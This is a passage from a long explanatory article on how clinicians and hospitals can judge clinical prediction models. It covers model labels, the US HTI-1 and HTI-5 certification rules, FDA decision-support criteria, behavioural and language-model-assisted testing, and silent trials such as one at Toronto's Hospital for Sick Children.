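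The sample label also has warnings against using the model in settings where nobody has evaluated it, after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation, and against assigning treatment automatically. These warnings are the easiest items to act on, but a clinician could misread the one about intensive care as evidence that the model fails there, when it means only that nobody has shown that it works there. Warnings also cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of. The one about intensive care triage exists because a colleague happened to ask about it at a meeting.

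None of these items can show whether the model is working today, because a label stays the same when, for example, a laboratory feed fails. Sendak and colleagues would have hospital committees, like those that oversee drugs, approve models and their labels. Such a committee could at least withdraw a label when it learned of a fault.

### Whether clinicians read and use such labels

Sendak and colleagues wrote that their label needed rigorous testing and that hospitals should not adopt it immediately. They borrow the philosopher Onora O'Neill's point that it is easy to publish information but hard to make sure that people can find, understand and judge it. The most similar label, a "Drug Facts" box that summarises a medicine's benefits and harms, has been tested in several randomised trials.

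Duke now makes Model Facts sheets for its machine learning projects, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*, an account of the institute that builds them. This shows that a hospital can produce the sheets routinely. No published study seems to have measured how often clinicians open one at work, whether they understand it, or whether it changes what they do for a patient.

The nearest evidence comes from interviews in which Dutch clinicians and AI specialists told Mingels and colleagues that they wanted the information inside the software, available whenever the model is in use. They also suggested presentations, e-learning and practice sessions. One clinician thought doctors would remember a presentation better if they could use the model that same day. Participants preferred statistical terms that clinicians already know, such as false positives, to developers' jargon. These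 suggestions are plausible, but clinicians who ask for information in an interview may still ignore it on a busy shift.

Researchers could test the label directly by giving it to half of a group of clinicians and showing everyone the same predictions, including some for patients outside the model's intended population. If the label works, the clinicians who have it should reject more of the out-of-scope predictions without rejecting more of the sound ones. If they reject more of both, the label has only lowered their trust in the model.

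### What HTI-1 required

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, certifies electronic record software. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, and 99% of them reported having it in 2024. A condition of certification therefore affects almost every American hospital.

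ONC (2024) revised the conditions for decision support in a rule known as HTI-1. By the end of 2024, vendors had to support "source attributes", facts about a decision support tool that its users can look up. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), a summary by a health technology association, lists the tool's developer, funding source, output, intended use and out-of-scope uses. Vendors also had to describe the training and test data and disclose whether a tool used particular demographic or social information. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay critical of the rule's repeal, counts 31 attributes for a predictive tool, including how developers validated it and would monitor it. The rule also required vendors to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied.

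These contents overlap heavily with the Model Facts label, but the rule did not require vendors to fit them on one page. Vendors had to write the descriptions in plain language, but they could show them directly, put them behind further clicks or link to them elsewhere. A vendor could therefore comply even if a nurse looking at an alert saw none of the information. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urges clinicians to say "show me the source attributes!" to their managers and vendors.

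### Why the agency removed the requirement

A year after the source attributes and risk-management duties took effect, the agency, then called ASTP/ONC, proposed to drop both in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025). It argued mainly that the information went unused. Vendors had reported that most clinical users lack the time or technical background for it. The agency knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified a source attribute, or that the requirement had led a hospital to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local data. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume the information would be valuable to hospitals and clinicians.

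This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The reports about clinicians came from a letter by a trade association of the vendors, who bore the cost of the requirement. Public evidence may also be missing only because nobody published any counts. Vendors can count how people use their software, and the same proposal cites such counts to show that hospitals widely use a different feature. In those test results, customers of Epic, the maker of the sepsis model, reconciled 66 million medications. The agency reports no comparable figures for source attributes.

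Information about a model could be useful even if clinicians at the bedside had no interest in it. A hospital committee choosing between two sepsis models has more time than a nurse and more use for a description of the training data. If the committee rejects a model after reading about it, the nurses benefit without reading anything themselves. The agency's remark about administrators covers such committees, but again it shows only that no public evidence exists.

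The agency's second argument is that the savings it predicted are not appearing. When it introduced the requirement, it estimated that hospitals would choose better models and save up to $3 billion over ten years on sepsis alone. That estimate may well have been too hopeful, since it assumed that hospitals would read the information and switch models because of it. However, vendors had been deploying the attributes only since the start of 2025, and the agency published its proposal that December, when less than one of the ten years had passed.

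The agency's third reason, which is harder to dismiss, is that HTI-1 applied only to vendors of certified record software, while other companies could sell similar models to the same hospitals without the same duties. Vendors called this unacceptable, and the agency conceded that it lacked the authority to treat all such products alike. A clinician could therefore look up the source of one risk score and find nothing about another from a different company. This uneven coverage is as much a reason to widen the rules as to have none, but ONC could not have widened them by itself.

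The remaining reasons are political. The agency wanted to promote innovation, and an executive order of January 2025 told departments to review their actions under an earlier, since-revoked order on AI safety. The agency acknowledged it had proposed the source attributes more than six months before the earlier order, but said its aims had been similar.

### What hospitals objected to, and who must now ask

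The proposal, which also covered many requirements unrelated to AI, drew more than 6,400 comments. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked the agency to keep the decision support requirements as they were. According to The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), other commenters argued more broadly that deregulation would shift work from vendors to their customers, who would have to check what the software could do and negotiate to keep those functions. They also feared that vendors would sell the lost features back as optional extras.

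ONC replied that customers are probably already paying for these features, and that separate charges would at least make the price visible. In its own economic analysis, ONC assumes that vendors will invest their savings in new technology rather than cut prices.

ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026. ONC had proposed to remove 34 of 60 certification criteria but removed only 14. It kept the privacy and security criteria that the hospital association had defended along with the source attributes. But according to The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), the rule removes the duties to support source attributes and to let users view and change them, along with the risk-management duties. ONC again relied on vendors' reports that most clinical users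 did not engage with the information.

Vendors may keep the information in their products, and some probably will because they have already written it. But from 28 December, a hospital can no longer rely on certification to ensure that the information exists or is up to date. The National Law Review advises developers of predictive tools to check what obligations they still have under customer contracts, nondiscrimination law and, where they apply, medical device rules.

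For most hospitals the contract will matter most, and the best time to ask for better terms is before signing it. A hospital could require the vendor to supply every item on the Model Facts label, notify it of each new version, and let it test the model and share the results. A large health system has lawyers and analysts who can negotiate these terms, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard ones, and its clinicians may then know less about the same model than colleagues in a city do. An individual doctor can still ask for the source attributes, as ONC once advised, but whether she gets them will depend on whether her hospital secured the right to them.

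### The FDA's four criteria

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that it revised in January 2026 and reissued on 29 January. The guidance is not legally binding, but vendors use it to judge whether the FDA will expect to oversee their product.

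The first criterion excludes software that analyses medical images, or signals from laboratory instruments and devices such as heart monitors. The networks that detected pneumonia in X-rays would fail this criterion, however clearly they were explained. The second requires the software to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline. The third requires it to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, so software that advises patients directly does not qualify.

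The FDA has read the third criterion to mean that software should inform a professional's judgement without replacing it, so it used to object to software that offered only one option. In the 2026 revision, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

The fourth criterion bears most directly on what clinicians can know. The software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on those recommendations when making decisions about a patient. Because both parts of the criterion concern intent, a vendor can meet it through the product's design and accompanying information, without measuring whether clinicians review that basis in practice.

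To give clinicians enough information, the FDA recommends that vendors state the intended use, users and patients, and list the inputs and explain why they matter. It also asks for a plain-language account of how the algorithm works, the data behind it and the results of clinical testing. Most of this is also on the Model Facts label. The FDA further recommends information about the patient at hand, such as a missing or unexpected laboratory value, which a printed label cannot provide. A doctor who can see that a score was calculated without a lactate result has a specific reason to doubt it.

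The criterion gives vendors a reason to publish such information even after HTI-5, because software that meets all four criteria stays outside the FDA's device rules. The reason is weaker for vendors whose products count as devices anyway.

The fourth criterion is hard to meet in urgent uses because a professional who must act within minutes has little time to review the software's output and is more likely to accept it as it stands. In the 2022 edition of the guidance, the FDA gave as an example of a device software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a professional. At Duke's limit of four high-risk alerts an hour, a nurse who spent five minutes reviewing the basis of each alert would lose 20 minutes of every hour before treating anybody. By contrast, a doctor planning five years of follow-up visits can take days to consider a prediction.

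### Whether anyone could review a machine-learned score

More time would solve only part of the problem. Suppose a simple rule raises an alert when a patient has at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. A doctor can check each sign, confirm that the count is correct, and decide that the patient is breathing fast because he is in pain. She has then reviewed the basis of the alert and can say where she disagrees with it.

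Suppose a neural network combines several dozen inputs into a score of 0.7. The doctor can confirm that the inputs are right, compare the patient with the population on the label and read the test results, but she cannot repeat the calculation or find where it went wrong. The description "a neural network trained on hospital records" may be accurate, but it contains nothing she can check against the patient.

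A clinician can still examine the patient and reach her own diagnosis, as Duke's emergency physicians do after every call from the rapid-response nurse. This protects patients from many false alerts, but it doesn't examine the basis of the score. If she finds no sign of sepsis, she can't tell whether the model is wrong or has detected a change she can't yet see.

Whether a machine-learned score can meet the fourth criterion therefore depends on what "basis" means. If it means the inputs, the training data and the evidence that the model works, a clinician with enough time and some statistical training can review it. London's argument about aspirin supports this reading. If it means how the model gets from a particular patient's data to a score, no clinician can review it for a large neural network. Models like the later pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues come closer to allowing that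 review, though a doctor would still need a few minutes to check how much each variable added to the risk.

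## Testing a model by changing its inputs

A clinician who cannot repeat a neural network's calculation can still change one of its inputs and check whether the output changes as medical knowledge would lead her to expect. This is called a behavioural test, and it doesn't require the code or the training data. For example, if she raises a patient's lactate value in the input and the predicted risk of sepsis falls, that result needs explaining.

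### Why two predictions are easier to check than one

Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis at 30% and she doesn't develop it. The estimate may still have been right, because seven in ten patients with that risk should stay free of sepsis. Doctors can't rerun her illness 100 times to count the outcomes, and if they treat her because of the score, they may change the outcome. Nobody has the correct answer to compare the output with, which software engineers call the oracle problem.

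A behavioural test compares two outputs, so the tester doesn't have to know whether the patient's true risk is 30% or 15%. The tester only has to know that the risk should not go down when her condition gets worse and nothing else changes. Engineers have tested ordinary software this way since the 1990s and call it metamorphic testing.

Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, sort the rules for clinical models into three types. Here x is the patient's original data, x′ is the changed data, f is the model's output and ε is a tolerance:

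- The output must not fall: f(x′) ≥ f(x) − ε
- The output must not rise: f(x′) ≤ f(x) + ε
- The output must not change: |f(x′) − f(x)| < ε

The tolerance keeps trivial changes in the prediction from counting as violations. Wu and colleagues set it at 0.01 for the first two types and 0.05 for the third, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a higher lactate lowers a patient's predicted risk from 0.200 to 0.195, the model passes, but if the risk drops to 0.150, it fails. But a fixed tolerance is lenient for patients at low risk, because a model could lower a predicted risk from 2% to 1% and still pass.

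### Five tests for a sepsis score

To run such tests, a clinician needs somewhere to enter invented patients, such as a test copy of the record system or a calculator from the vendor. The live record is never suitable, because a false entry could set off a real alert. She also needs the list of inputs, which would be on a Model Facts label.

She starts by inventing a patient, say a 68-year-old woman with a cough, a temperature of 37.0 °C, a heart rate of 90, a systolic blood pressure of 125, a lactate of 1.5 mmol/L and a low platelet count of 90. Before looking at any score, she writes down five changes, the rule for each and the medical reason, because it is easy to find a reason for almost any score after seeing it. She then enters the patient and notes the score. For each test, she makes one change, notes the new score and restores the original value.

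The scores below are invented too. The starting score is 0.22 each time.

| Change | Rule | Reason | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate from 1.5 to 4.5 | Must not fall | High lactate suggests poor blood flow to the tissues | 0.34 | Pass |
| Heart rate to 120 and systolic pressure to 85 | Must not fall | Together they suggest shock | 0.41 | Pass |
| Temperature from 37.0 to 39.0 °C | Must not fall | Fever suggests infection | 0.215 | Pass, within tolerance |
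| Platelets from 90 to 220 | Must not rise | A normal count removes a sign of organ damage | 0.26 | Violation |
| Temperature entered as 98.6 °F | Must not change | It is the same temperature | 0.58 | Violation |

The last result would point to a fault in how the software converts units, which an engineer could probably confirm in minutes. The platelet result is harder to interpret. The clinician should first check her typing and repeat the test on other invented patients, including some who are younger and some who are much sicker. If the unexpected result persists, she can send the developer the two records and their scores, which are far more useful than a general complaint that the model seems unreliable.

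To test a model that uses trends, such as Sepsis Watch, a clinician needs a series of readings for each invented patient. If she raises only the latest lactate, she is testing how the model responds to a sudden rise, which may not be what she intended.

### A patient who tested the liver transplant score

People without access to a model's code have already found serious problems by changing its inputs. Since 2018, the UK has matched donated livers to patients with the Transplant Benefit Score, which subtracts a patient's predicted survival without a transplant from the predicted survival with one. In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe how Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient with cystic fibrosis, asked the National Health Service to explain the score and was repeatedly told that she wouldn't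 understand. She then used a web calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team to discover how strongly the score worked against younger patients. It counted survival only up to five years, so it ignored most of the life that a young patient could gain.

Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) pointed out in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* that the score could predict longer survival without a transplant if a patient had cancer than if he didn't. This made his need for a liver look smaller. Patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years, and a 2022 revision addressed this.

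Reading the formulas would probably not have exposed the cancer problem. The score used regression models with visible weights, but it had one set of weights for patients with cancer and another for everyone else. Narayanan and colleagues explain that each set could look sensible by itself, and that the absurdity appeared only when someone switched a patient from one set to the other. A behavioural test makes this switch by changing the cancer input.

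### When a violation is not a fault

A good model can sometimes fail a test because the rule behind the test is wrong. A low temperature can also be a sign of sepsis, so the predicted risk should fall as a patient's temperature rises from 35 to 37 °C, then increase as it rises to 39 °C. A model that does this would break a rule that a higher temperature must never lower the risk. Similarly, in the International Stroke Trial, a large study from the 1990s, patients with low or high blood pressure had worse outcomes than those in between. A rule about such an input has to state the range in which it applies.

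Inputs that depend on each other cause a different problem. The SOFA score, for example, adds up signs of organ failure, several of them from blood tests. If a tester raises the score by two points but leaves those blood tests normal, the record contradicts itself. The model was never trained on such a patient, so its output is a poor guide to how it handles real ones. The tester should change linked values together, such as the heart rate and blood pressure in the table.

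Treatment can also produce a violation, much as it made asthma look protective in the pneumonia data. If a hospital sends every patient with a lactate above 4 to intensive care, a model that predicts deaths accurately may show a drop in risk above that level. Whether the violation matters depends on the decision the score is meant to support.

Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, offer a way to make these assumptions explicit. The tester specifies which inputs can change, which must change together and what else is likely to follow. A program then samples many permitted changes and estimates the model's responsiveness, which is the probability that a change produces an output in a chosen target range:

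ρ(x) = P[f(x′) is in the target range]

They applied this to the part of the liver score that predicts survival without a transplant. They simulated 1,000 patients without cancer, then gave each of them cancer and counted any drop in predicted survival as correct. The first version of the test changed only the cancer fields, the second also varied the blood results, and the third also gave some patients kidney problems or a hospital admission. In at least one version, predicted survival did not fall for 99.9% of the youngest patients and 74% of those over 60, but for only 12% of those aged 40 to 59. A clinician who tested only one 50-year-old might easily have missed the problem.

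The exact percentages should be treated with caution. Cheon and colleagues show that claiming responsiveness is below a threshold τ, with a 5% chance of error, requires more than log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − τ) samples. That means at least 29 samples for a threshold of 10% and at least 299 for 1%. For the liver score, they describe a threshold of 1% but only 30 samples per patient, which is too few by their own formula.

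The same arithmetic applies to testing by hand. If a model breaks a rule for one patient in ten, the chance that 29 randomly chosen patients will all pass is 0.9²⁹, or about 5%. So 29 passes make a violation rate above 10% unlikely, if the tester chose the patients at random. They don't rule out a fault that affects one patient in 100.

### A pilot study with heart disease models

Wu and colleagues tried their rules in a pilot study in July 2026. They set aside 61 of 303 patient records to test three models that predict heart disease. The models had AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.90. Four of the rules required that the predicted risk not fall when age, resting blood pressure, cholesterol or ST depression increased. ST depression is a change on a heart tracing that can mean the heart muscle is short of blood. The fifth rule required that the prediction stay the same when the patient's sex was swapped.

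All three models broke the ST depression rule for at least 77% of patients. Logistic regression also broke the blood pressure rule for 67% of patients and the cholesterol rule for 80%, but it never broke the age rule. A single fault can cause violations for many patients. In a simple logistic regression, raising an input moves every patient's predicted risk in the same direction, so one weight with the wrong sign caused all 41 blood pressure violations. Predicted risk also fell for the other 20 patients, but the drop was within the tolerance.

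Some of the violations may not be faults. The team plans to have two or three intensive care physicians review its rules for hospital models, and to check each rule's direction against real data, but it did neither for the five rules in the pilot. The rule about sex is especially doubtful, because men tend to develop heart disease earlier than women and a good model might use a patient's sex. When three different models all reverse a familiar warning sign such as ST depression, the cause could be an error in the data they share, but the pilot doesn't establish whether it is.

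Wu and colleagues also introduced a deliberate error by reversing the sign of every blood pressure, so that 130 became −130, and retraining the models. The AUROC changed by at most 0.007, while the violation rate for the blood pressure rule fell by 31 to 67 percentage points, to zero. The rate fell only because a filter removed any patient whose changed blood pressure lay outside 80 to 220. Every value was now negative, so it removed all 61 patients. The result is therefore not strong evidence that behavioural tests catch errors the AUROC misses. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that no cases remained and argue that losing every case is itself a warning. It is, but a basic check for impossible blood pressures would have given the same warning without any behavioural rule.

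There was also little error for the AUROC to detect, because the team reversed the blood pressures in both the training and the test data. Logistic regression could therefore reverse its weight for blood pressure and give every patient the same risk as before. A sign error that appeared only in the live data, after training, would be far more dangerous, but the pilot didn't test one.

### Can a language model do the testing?

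All these tests depend on someone thinking of the right rule. A language model could do some of that work by choosing the invented patients and looking for odd behaviour itself. In November 2026, Liu and Yang tested this in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, using flaws they had planted and could therefore check.

They used records from the International Stroke Trial, which had enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. They trained each model to predict one of two outcomes from 25 facts recorded when each patient joined: death within six months, or death or dependency at six months. They used four types of model for each outcome, from logistic regression to a neural network, giving eight clean models with an AUROC of about 0.79. They then made three flawed copies of each, for a total of 32 models.

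Liu and Yang planted the flaws in the models' log-odds, the scale on which logistic regression adds up the effects of its inputs. Subtracting 1.0 on this scale lowers a risk of 50% to 27% and a risk of 20% to 8%.

| Planted flaw | Example | Language model: runs that found it | Script: models in which it found the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk too low in a subgroup | Women who had lost half their field of vision | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
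| Risk factor reversed | Older patients less likely to die | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Abrupt step with no medical basis | Risk jumps when systolic pressure exceeds 159 | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could only write code that sent data for invented patients to a model and returned the predictions. It could not see the models' weights or any patient's outcome. It audited each model three separate times, and an audit typically took 16 minutes. Its instructions didn't mention planted flaws, but they told it to look for problems of exactly these three kinds. A program scored the answers by rules that Liu and Yang had fixed beforehand.

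GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result rests on 24 models. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 23 of them, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversals, in which a disorder of spatial perception lowered the predicted risk of death.

Liu and Yang wrote a short program to look for the flaws, and it found all 24. The program had an advantage, because Liu and Yang knew what kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. Still, a hospital that knows which flaws it is worried about may not need a language model to look for them.

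GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the judging program could check, 655 (60%) failed, although Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail. Most of the failed reports described something real. In 412 of them, the predictive model did behave as reported, but the effect was below the cutoff of 0.25 in log-odds. A change of that size would raise a 20% risk to about 24%. Another 79 were true of some patients but not on average. The remaining 164, or 15% of the reports checked, described behaviour that the program could not find in the predictive model. Liu and Yang devised this breakdown after seeing the results, so it is less reliable than the 60% figure.

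Liu and Yang also asked GPT-6 Astra for relationships in the clean models that medicine would not expect, in case a model had learned something new. Of the 601 it proposed, 68 (11%) held up when tested on patients who had joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. A standard statistical search produced 101 relationships, of which 28% held up. After they screened both lists against the training data, the two methods did about equally well, at 33% and 30%.

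### What a clinician could conclude from such an audit

The planted flaw was the first problem on the list in 68 of the 69 runs that found it. This is the most useful result for a clinician, because she could check the first item by entering two invented patients who differ only in that respect and seeing whether the model behaves as described. If it does, she has a real finding about the model, whether or not she trusts language models.

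A clinician could not conclude that a model is flawed because the audit lists problems. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, and it listed more problems per run for clean models than for flawed ones. Even a confirmed problem can be minor, since the first item passed the check in six of the 24 clean runs. Suppose that one model in ten has a flaw as large as the planted ones and that the auditor performs as it did here. Among 100 models, the check would confirm a serious flaw as the first item for about nine models and a lesser irregularity for about 22 sound ones. Someone with medical knowledge would have to tell the two groups apart.

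A clinician could not conclude that a model is sound just because an audit finds nothing serious, either. The planted flaws were large, and the instructions named their types. A hospital's own model might fail in a way that nobody anticipated, or use hundreds of inputs that change hourly instead of 25 fixed ones. The auditor also sent data for invented patients directly to the model, so it could not have detected a broken laboratory feed.

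A doctor should trust the unexpected relationships less than anything else in the audit. About nine in ten were not confirmed in later patients, even though many of those accurately described the model. If she changed her practice because of one, she would probably be acting on noise.

### Audits of hidden bias and of image models

In a companion study, *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) asked whether an auditor needs to see inside the model. They simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and trained a neural network on records that left out some deaths of women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying relatives home. The network therefore underestimated these women's risk of death. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, identified the group in all six runs, three with access to the network's weights and three with only its predictions. It raised one false alarm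 in six runs on a network without the bias.

This kind of fault is hard to find with outcome data. If a hospital compared the predictions with its own recorded deaths, the two would agree well if the same deaths were missing from its records. Auditing the model with queries can reveal that it predicts a lower risk of death for older women farmers than their other characteristics suggest, and someone who knows the region might then guess why.

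If predictions are enough for an audit, a hospital needs to ask the vendor only for permission to send invented patients to the model, and the vendor can keep its weights secret. But the evidence comes from small networks and simulated patients, and the results varied with the auditor. One of the three other language models that Liu and Yang tried missed the group. A simple script found the group in under a second, though it put the age limit at 70 instead of 65.

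Altering an image tests an image model in the same way that raising a lactate value tests a model that uses lab results. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes a tool called ModelAuditor. It uses a language model to question the user about where the hospital will use the image model, and then to select suitable changes, such as different lighting, zoom or compression. ModelAuditor measures how far these changes reduce performance, so unlike the stroke audit, it needs images with known diagnoses. An audit takes less than ten minutes on a laptop and costs under 50 cents.

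They told it that rural clinics would use a melanoma model with smartphone photographs. It found that modest changes in brightness reduced the model's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. Its plain-language summary warned that the model would miss one in three melanomas under typical clinic lighting. At a sensitivity of 0.47, the model misses more than half, and even at 0.59 it misses about four in ten. A clinician who read only the summary would have thought the model safer than it was.

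Retraining image models with the changes ModelAuditor recommended recovered 15 to 25% of the performance they had lost on images from elsewhere. This was more than a standard method recovered, but most of the loss remained. Kuhn and Buettner also caution that no set of simulated changes can cover everything that happens in a clinic.

### What a model can get wrong and still pass

Even a careful set of rules misses faults. *Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster* (2019) describes using 19 rules to test forecasting software outside medicine. The rules exposed eight problems in a program that had already passed the usual training and validation, but they caught only 29 of the 44 bugs that the researchers deliberately inserted.

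More rules would catch more bugs, but they could not show that the predictions are accurate. A sepsis model that gave every patient a risk of 7% would pass all three types of test because its output never changes, yet it would be useless at the bedside. A clinician could catch it by adding a rule that the risk must rise by some minimum amount when the patient gets much worse. But a model that ranked patients sensibly and gave each of them twice their true risk could also pass that rule, and nobody could detect the error without comparing its predictions with what happened to real patients.

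## Checking a model on a hospital's own patients

A hospital can compare a model's predictions with its own patients' outcomes at four stages: in tests on past records, in tests on current patients with the output hidden, during a launch on one or two wards, and after a full launch. A fault does the least harm if the hospital finds it while testing on past records, because no patient's care has yet depended on the model.

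### Testing on past records

In retrospective local validation, a hospital runs the model on patients it has already treated and compares the predictions with what happened. The hospital needs the inputs that were available at the time of each prediction. These are hard to recover because the current record may include a laboratory result that arrived six hours after the prediction, or a diagnosis that a clerk added after discharge. A model that receives this later information will seem more accurate in the test than it would be on the ward. If the vendor has tuned the model to the hospital's records, the test patients must also come from a later period than those records.

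Data analysts can extract the records, but clinical experts have to decide which patients had the outcome. Wong and colleagues, in their 2026 study of the second Epic sepsis model, identified sepsis with the Sepsis-3 criteria, a published definition that analysts can apply to the record. They acknowledge that applying the criteria doesn't always give the same answer as a physician's review of the case by hand. A hospital can check how much this matters by asking physicians to review a sample of charts.

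Some outcomes also take a long time to arrive. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes a model at the University of California, Davis, that predicts unplanned admissions and emergency visits over the next 12 months. The BE-FAIR team needed a year of outcomes before they could check it.

### Comparing expected and observed events

Anyone with a spreadsheet can check whether a model's risks are too high or too low overall. One column holds each patient's predicted risk, and another holds a 1 if the event happened and a 0 if it didn't. The first column adds up to the number of events the model predicts, and the second to the number that occurred. For 2,000 patients with a mean predicted risk of 10%, the expected number is 200. If only 120 patients had the event, then:

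Observed ÷ expected = 120 ÷ 200 = 0.6

The model overstated the risk, which was about 6% on average. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because if all 2,000 patients had a true risk of 10%, the number of events would usually fall between about 174 and 226. With only 100 patients, six events instead of the expected ten would give the same ratio, but a count that low would occur about 12% of the time even if the model were right.

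A ratio of 1 can hide errors that cancel out:

| | Expected events | Observed events | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patients given a 5% risk | 50 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 patients given a 15% risk | 150 | 100 | 0.67 |
| All 2,000 patients | 200 | 200 | 1.0 |

Analysts should therefore repeat the calculation for different levels of risk and different groups of patients. The Davis team compared predicted and actual events by race and ethnicity, gender and location. The calculation works only for predicted probabilities, so a hospital using the Epic sepsis score has to count correct alerts instead.

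Before seeing any results, a hospital should decide which ones would stop the launch. A poor ratio alone is a reason to delay, because developers can often fix it by rescaling the predicted risks. Poor discrimination is a reason to stop, because rescaling doesn't change how the model ranks patients. The hospital should also stop if the model would raise more false alerts than staff can handle, or if it misses most cases in any group of patients.

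### Why experience with a model cannot verify it

A doctor who has seen a model make 20 correct predictions in a row may feel sure that it works. But by the same arithmetic as for behavioural tests, the run rules out only error rates above about 14% with 95% confidence, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. For n correct predictions in a row:

Highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Correct predictions in a row | Highest plausible error rate |
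|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For the longer runs, dividing 3 by the number of predictions gives almost the same answer. One mistake among the 20 would raise the limit from 14% to about 22%.

Most predictions are easy to get right. On a ward where 5% of patients develop sepsis, a program that never raised an alert would have a 36% chance of being right about 20 patients in a row. To judge whether a model detects sepsis, a doctor has to count only the patients who developed it. If she treats 20 of them a year, she would need 15 years to see 300, and the hospital would probably have replaced the model by then. She would also have to find out what happened to each patient, which doctors often don't.

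Even a whole hospital can have too few events to measure a model's detection rate precisely. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* describes a three-month live test on 2,625 patients, with only 86 deteriorations. The most urgent alert detected 14% of these, or about 12, so its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 23%.

A hospital needs about 100 patients with the outcome to measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within eight percentage points. If 5% of inpatients develop sepsis, the hospital would have to follow about 2,000 inpatients.

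### A silent trial in Toronto

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the model on current patients but hides its output from the staff who treat them. This tests the live data feed as well as the model. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto that exposed a serious fault.

The model analysed ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney when urine drains poorly. It predicted which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery, so that other children might avoid invasive tests. On images the developers had held back from training, it had an AUROC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%.

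From August to December 2020, a research team recorded the model's predictions for 523 kidney scans from 150 children. The clinical team did not see the predictions and treated the children as usual. The model's AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. It had classified every kidney as obstructed, which gave it a specificity of zero and a sensitivity of 100%, a figure that could have been misleading if reported alone.

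The main problem was the file format. The developers had trained the model on JPEG images, and the new images were PNG files. When the researchers converted these to JPEGs, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. The children in the trial were also younger, at an average of 35 weeks instead of 61, and the obstruction was more often on the right, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

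The researchers retrained the model on both sets of images. Because these included the first trial's data, they needed new patients to test the retrained model, so they ran a second silent trial on 711 scans from 202 children. The AUROC was 0.91, the sensitivity 97% and the specificity 54%. At those rates, the model would have flagged about 366 scans, of which 73 (20%) showed an obstructed kidney. The model could help rule out an obstruction, but a flag from it would be a poor reason to operate.

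Kwong and colleagues also checked the model by sex, side of the swelling, ultrasound machine and postal code. They took a sensitivity above 90% in each group as support for the model's safety. Sensitivity was 100% among girls, but only six scans in the second trial showed an obstructed kidney in a girl. By the formula above, getting all six right is compatible with missing up to 39% of such cases.

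If a model does much worse in a silent trial than on past records, a hospital should not launch it until someone has found the cause and tested the fix on new patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends that a silent trial also cover missing data, delays, and how often patients fall outside the group the model was designed for. Frequent problems in these areas are also reasons to stop, even when the AUROC is good.

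### How hospitals run silent trials

Performance may fall less than it did in Toronto. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a language-model system that searches clinical notes for harms from cancer immunotherapy. In a three-month silent trial on 884 notes, the system did somewhat worse than it had on past records. Its rating of the harm's severity matched that of human reviewers in 62% of notes.

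The approval a hospital needs for a silent trial depends on the country. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a National Health Service hospital trust in the UK could approve the trial as a service evaluation because it did not change anyone's care. The team then used the results to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety documents. In the United States, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, such studies usually qualify for a faster ethics review, but the ethics board must still determine whether the software is a medical device.

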